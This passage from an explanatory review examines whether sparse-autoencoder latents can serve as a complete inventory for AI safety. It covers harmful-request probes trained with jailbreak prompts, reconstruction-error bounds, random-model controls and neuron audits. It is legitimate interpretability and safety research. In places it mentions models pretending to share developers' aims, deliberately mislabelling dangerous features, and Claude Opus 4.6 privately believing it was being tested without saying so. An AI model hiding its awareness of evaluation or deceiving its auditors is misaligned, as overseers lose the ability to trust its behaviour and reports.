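A search of the latents' labels for a concept could find nothing for several reasons. The concept might be in the reconstruction error, or in a latent with no label. Its latent might have a label that mentions only a more common meaning. Or the concept might be spread over many latents, none of which represents it well.

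Smith and colleagues came close to testing this inference, although their experiment concerned harmful requests and not deception. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, on the chat-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B to recognize requests for help with something harmful. The training set had about 4,000 prompts. Some of the harmful ones included jailbreaks, which are additions meant to get around a model's safety training. Some of the harmless ones quoted a harmful request but only asked, for example, how many words it contained. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and harmless variations that the probes hadn't seen.

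| What the probe could use | Training prompts | New kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The full activation at layer 20 | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| About 20 latents | Good fit | Distinctly worse than the full activation |
| One latent | Poor fit | Much worse than the full activation |

Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap to the full-activation probe. So anyone searching the labels for a latent that marks harmful requests would at best have found an unreliable one, even though a simple probe could detect such requests from the activations.

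Smith and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may have a concept of harmful intent that the SAE failed to learn, or it may have no single concept of this kind, and the probe combined many others. In the second case, the SAE could be a good inventory and the inference from labels would still fail, because the inventory wouldn't include harmful intent, the property that matters for safety.

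### How small would the unexplained part have to be?

The inference might still work if the unexplained part of the activation were too small to matter. Let E be the set of latents with usable explanations and U the set without. An activation is then

x = b_dec + Σ_{i in E} f_i d_i + r

where r = Σ_{i in U} f_i d_i + e is the unexplained part, and e is the reconstruction error. Suppose that later layers read a dangerous concept along some direction w of length 1, and that it affects behavior only if it contributes at least τ along w. The contribution of the unexplained part is w · r, which can't be larger than the length of r. So the unexplained part is harmless in this respect if

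‖r‖ < τ on every input.

This doesn't require anyone to know w, but it does require a value for τ. A reasonable choice is the strength of one typical latent, since single latents can sometimes change what a model writes. Suppose also that the active latents are about equally strong and roughly perpendicular, and that all of them have explanations. If ε is the share of the activations' variance that the SAE fails to reconstruct, the error is smaller than one typical latent only if

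ε < 1 / (L0 + 1).

For its error to be smaller than one typical latent's contribution, an SAE with an L0 of 80, such as the layer-12 SAE of Gemma 2 2B, has to miss less than 1.2% of the variance. With Llama Scope's L0 of 50, the limit is 2%. If an SAE with an L0 of 80 misses 10% of the variance, its error is about as large as nine typical latents combined.

The limit on unexplained latents is just as strict. Even if the SAE's reconstruction were perfect, a single unexplained latent of typical strength would reach τ.

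The bound also has to hold on every input, not just on average. An SAE that fails completely on one token in 100 and is perfect on the rest has an average ε of about 1%, which passes. But the dangerous behavior could depend on the tokens where it fails.

The bound also doesn't cover combinations of explained latents. Twenty latents with harmless labels could together represent something that none of the labels mentions, much as the harmful-request probe combined about 20 latents.

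A more drastic approach is to force r to zero by running the model on the explained latents alone. Nothing unexplained could then pass through that layer, whatever the input. Later layers could still compute the dangerous concept from the explained latents, so every layer would need the same restriction. This would also make the model perform worse.

### The cost of reconstruction error

The loss in performance is probably large even if one keeps every latent, explained or not. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that replacing a language model's residual stream at one layer with a state-of-the-art SAE's reconstruction usually makes its predictions about as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Using SAEs at several layers could make this worse. The estimate is an extrapolation from scaling curves, which relate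 prediction loss to training computation, and it isn't specific to Gemma Scope or Llama Scope.

The usual metric, "loss recovered", makes this damage hard to see because it compares the SAE's reconstruction with replacing the activations by zeros. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, which rises to 2.4 with the SAE and to 12 with zeros. The loss recovered is then (12 − 2.4)/(12 − 2), or 96%, even though the SAE raises the loss by 20%.

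But most of that 2.0 may be unavoidable, because no model can predict text perfectly. If only 0.4 of it is avoidable, the SAE has doubled the avoidable part. If the avoidable part is proportional to C^(−0.15), where C is the training compute, doubling it is equivalent to cutting C by about 99%. These numbers are invented, but they show how an SAE can score 96% and still degrade the model as much as a hundredfold cut in training compute would.

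Leo Gao basically agreed with Bushnaq in a reply, adding that comparisons with zeros give "misleadingly big numbers". Gao also proposed judging SAEs on whether people can give necessary and sufficient explanations for when latents fire. Neel Nanda, a co-author of *Gemma Scope*, thought the criticism seemed true but said it is usually hard to find the right scaling curve for a model. He guessed that SAEs can be useful anyway.

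The share of variance that an SAE misses is a poor guide to how much the missing part matters, which makes coverage harder to judge. Lieberum and colleagues report that Gemma Scope's SAEs miss roughly the same share at the residual stream, the MLP outputs and the attention outputs, but that replacing the residual stream with its SAE reconstruction raises the model's loss the most. They think this is because all information from earlier layers has to pass through the residual stream, while a single MLP or attention block adds only a small part of it.

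The contents of the error are also unclear. Some of it may be noise that can be left out of an inventory. But the probes that Smith and colleagues trained on SAE reconstructions did worse, so at least some of the missing information is probably relevant to safety.

### Good labels for a model that has learned nothing

Suppose an SAE had no reconstruction error and a high-scoring label for every latent. The labels might still describe the text more than the model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this by training SAEs on language models with random weights. (In the similar-sounding control for Gemma Scope's ratings, it was the SAE that had random weights.)

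They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in five versions:

| Version | What was different |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Re-randomized, including embeddings | All weights were random, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights |
| Re-randomized, excluding embeddings | As above, but with the trained embedding and unembedding matrices |
| Step 0 | The weights were those the model had before training |
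| Control | The weights were the trained ones, but each token got a new random vector every time it appeared |

For each version, Heap and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on 100 million tokens, with 32 active latents per token. They sampled 100 latents from each SAE, had Llama 3.1 70B write labels, and scored the labels mainly by fuzzing. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the random models overlapped with those for the trained model, while the control stayed near chance. Some experiments used a billion tokens instead, with similar results.

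The control suggests why, since a random transformer still gives a given token the same starting vector each time, and its layers may preserve enough of that vector for an SAE to recover it. A latent that fires on "station" is then easy to label, even though the model has learned nothing about stations.

To check whether the latents differed in other ways, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation is spread over different tokens:

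H = −Σ_t q_t log₂ q_t

Here q_t is token t's share of the latent's total activation in its strongest examples. H is 0 for a latent that fires on a single token and 3 bits for one that fires equally on eight tokens. In the trained models, H rose in later layers, as one would expect if the latents became more abstract. In the random models, H tended to be lower, and the latents didn't become more complex in later layers. So the SAEs found something different in the trained models, but the label scores didn't reflect that difference.

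Some evidence points the other way. Heap and colleagues cite an earlier Anthropic study in which label scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer models. Their own results partly agree, since small random models scored relatively low, and the gap between random and trained models narrowed as size increased. They also cite work on chess models, where SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. Their explanation is that rare words in a text tend to correspond to concepts, while a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, needn't be rare.

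Heap and colleagues also point out that an SAE trained on a random transformer might correctly describe the basic computation the model performs, which may amount to passing on the structure of its input. This is a fair defense of SAEs, but it doesn't support treating their latents as an inventory of learned concepts, because the label score is the same whether or not the model learned anything.

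The result means a high average score can't establish that the learned-content condition holds. It doesn't show that the labels in Gemma Scope and Llama Scope are wrong, or that their latents only track single tokens. For deception, a label such as "forms of the word lie" would be weak evidence of a concept even with a perfect score, since a random model could have such a latent too. Better evidence would be a latent that fires on many different descriptions of deception and stays off for "lie down".

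### Would a list of neurons work better?

The case for SAEs rests on the view that neurons are too tangled to interpret. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026), an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, disputes this. It argues that neurons which seem to have unrelated functions have mostly extended a single function step by step. For example, one neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then also to "diy", and eventually to the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

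In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative sign of a neuron's activation) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% aren't yet understood. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on how weak an activation one counts and on what one regards as a single thing.

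An inventory of neurons has the advantage of no reconstruction error in the MLP's output, because the neurons' activations determine that output exactly. But it doesn't cover the attention blocks or the residual stream, which has no neurons of its own. The unexplained share is also too large for enumerative safety. In a model with a million neurons, and so two million poles, 2% to 4% would be 40,000 to 80,000 unexplained poles.

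*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's companion paper, describes neurons as sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) points out that the Goodfire paper's sparsity figures all come from one model. In that model, keeping only the strongest 7.8% of neurons in the parts of the network selected for each token raised the loss by 2.9%.

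inneratom-ai allowed the same increase in loss and measured how many neurons 23 open models needed per token. The share needed fell with size in all four families of ordinary (dense) models, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3. But the number rose, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. Someone trying to account for a single prediction would therefore have far more neurons to look up in a larger model, even if each one were easy to read.

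Other researchers have been more dismissive. According to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. That figure doesn't necessarily contradict the 90%, because one can know what a neuron responds to without knowing how millions of neurons together produce an answer.

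### Does the list have to be complete?

An incomplete list can show that something is present, but not that it is absent. Smith and colleagues used SAE latents to discover that their harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. A probe could have learned to detect the brackets instead of the harm, so they removed the differences. The thousands of other latents without an explanation didn't matter for this purpose. They add that simpler methods might have worked as well.

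Used like this, an SAE is a form of clustering. Each latent groups similar pieces of text, and a person decides whether the grouping is informative. A grouping can be informative even if the latent mixes two concepts, or if an SAE trained with a different seed would have grouped the text differently.

Smith and colleagues accept that a rough understanding could be enough for important goals, such as finding out whether a model is only pretending to share its developers' aims. But they argue that if SAEs will help with such goals, they should already let people do something that other methods can't. They found few convincing cases, and their team made SAE research a lower priority. Better latent labels wouldn't have changed the main result, since the probe that beat the SAEs didn't use them.

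Another view is that the unexplained latents are work still to be done. Researchers have made some progress, for example on the dense latents that Anthropic once took for noise. Olah suggests that people might understand even a list of millions of features as they understand a well-organized database, because features often come in families, such as neurons for a given word in a given language. But this only helps with latents that have something to explain, because if a latent is noise, researchers can at most show that it is harmless.

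Finishing the work would also mean relying on language models to write and check the labels. Olah worries about using AI to audit AI safety, because it may be unclear whether the auditing model can be trusted. Labelling mistakes matter more in a safety inventory, which would fail its purpose if the model mislabelled a few dangerous features, deliberately or not.

The two teams most closely associated with this research have since moved away from the goal of a complete account. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's team said it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it can measure progress directly. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports a similar change at Anthropic. The team previously aimed mainly to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to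 work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, present one of Anthropic's newer methods, which doesn't use a list of latents. They train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers checked these cases with other methods. The descriptions can reveal a concept that no one thought to look for, but each covers only a single activation, so they don't provide a list that could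 be checked in full.
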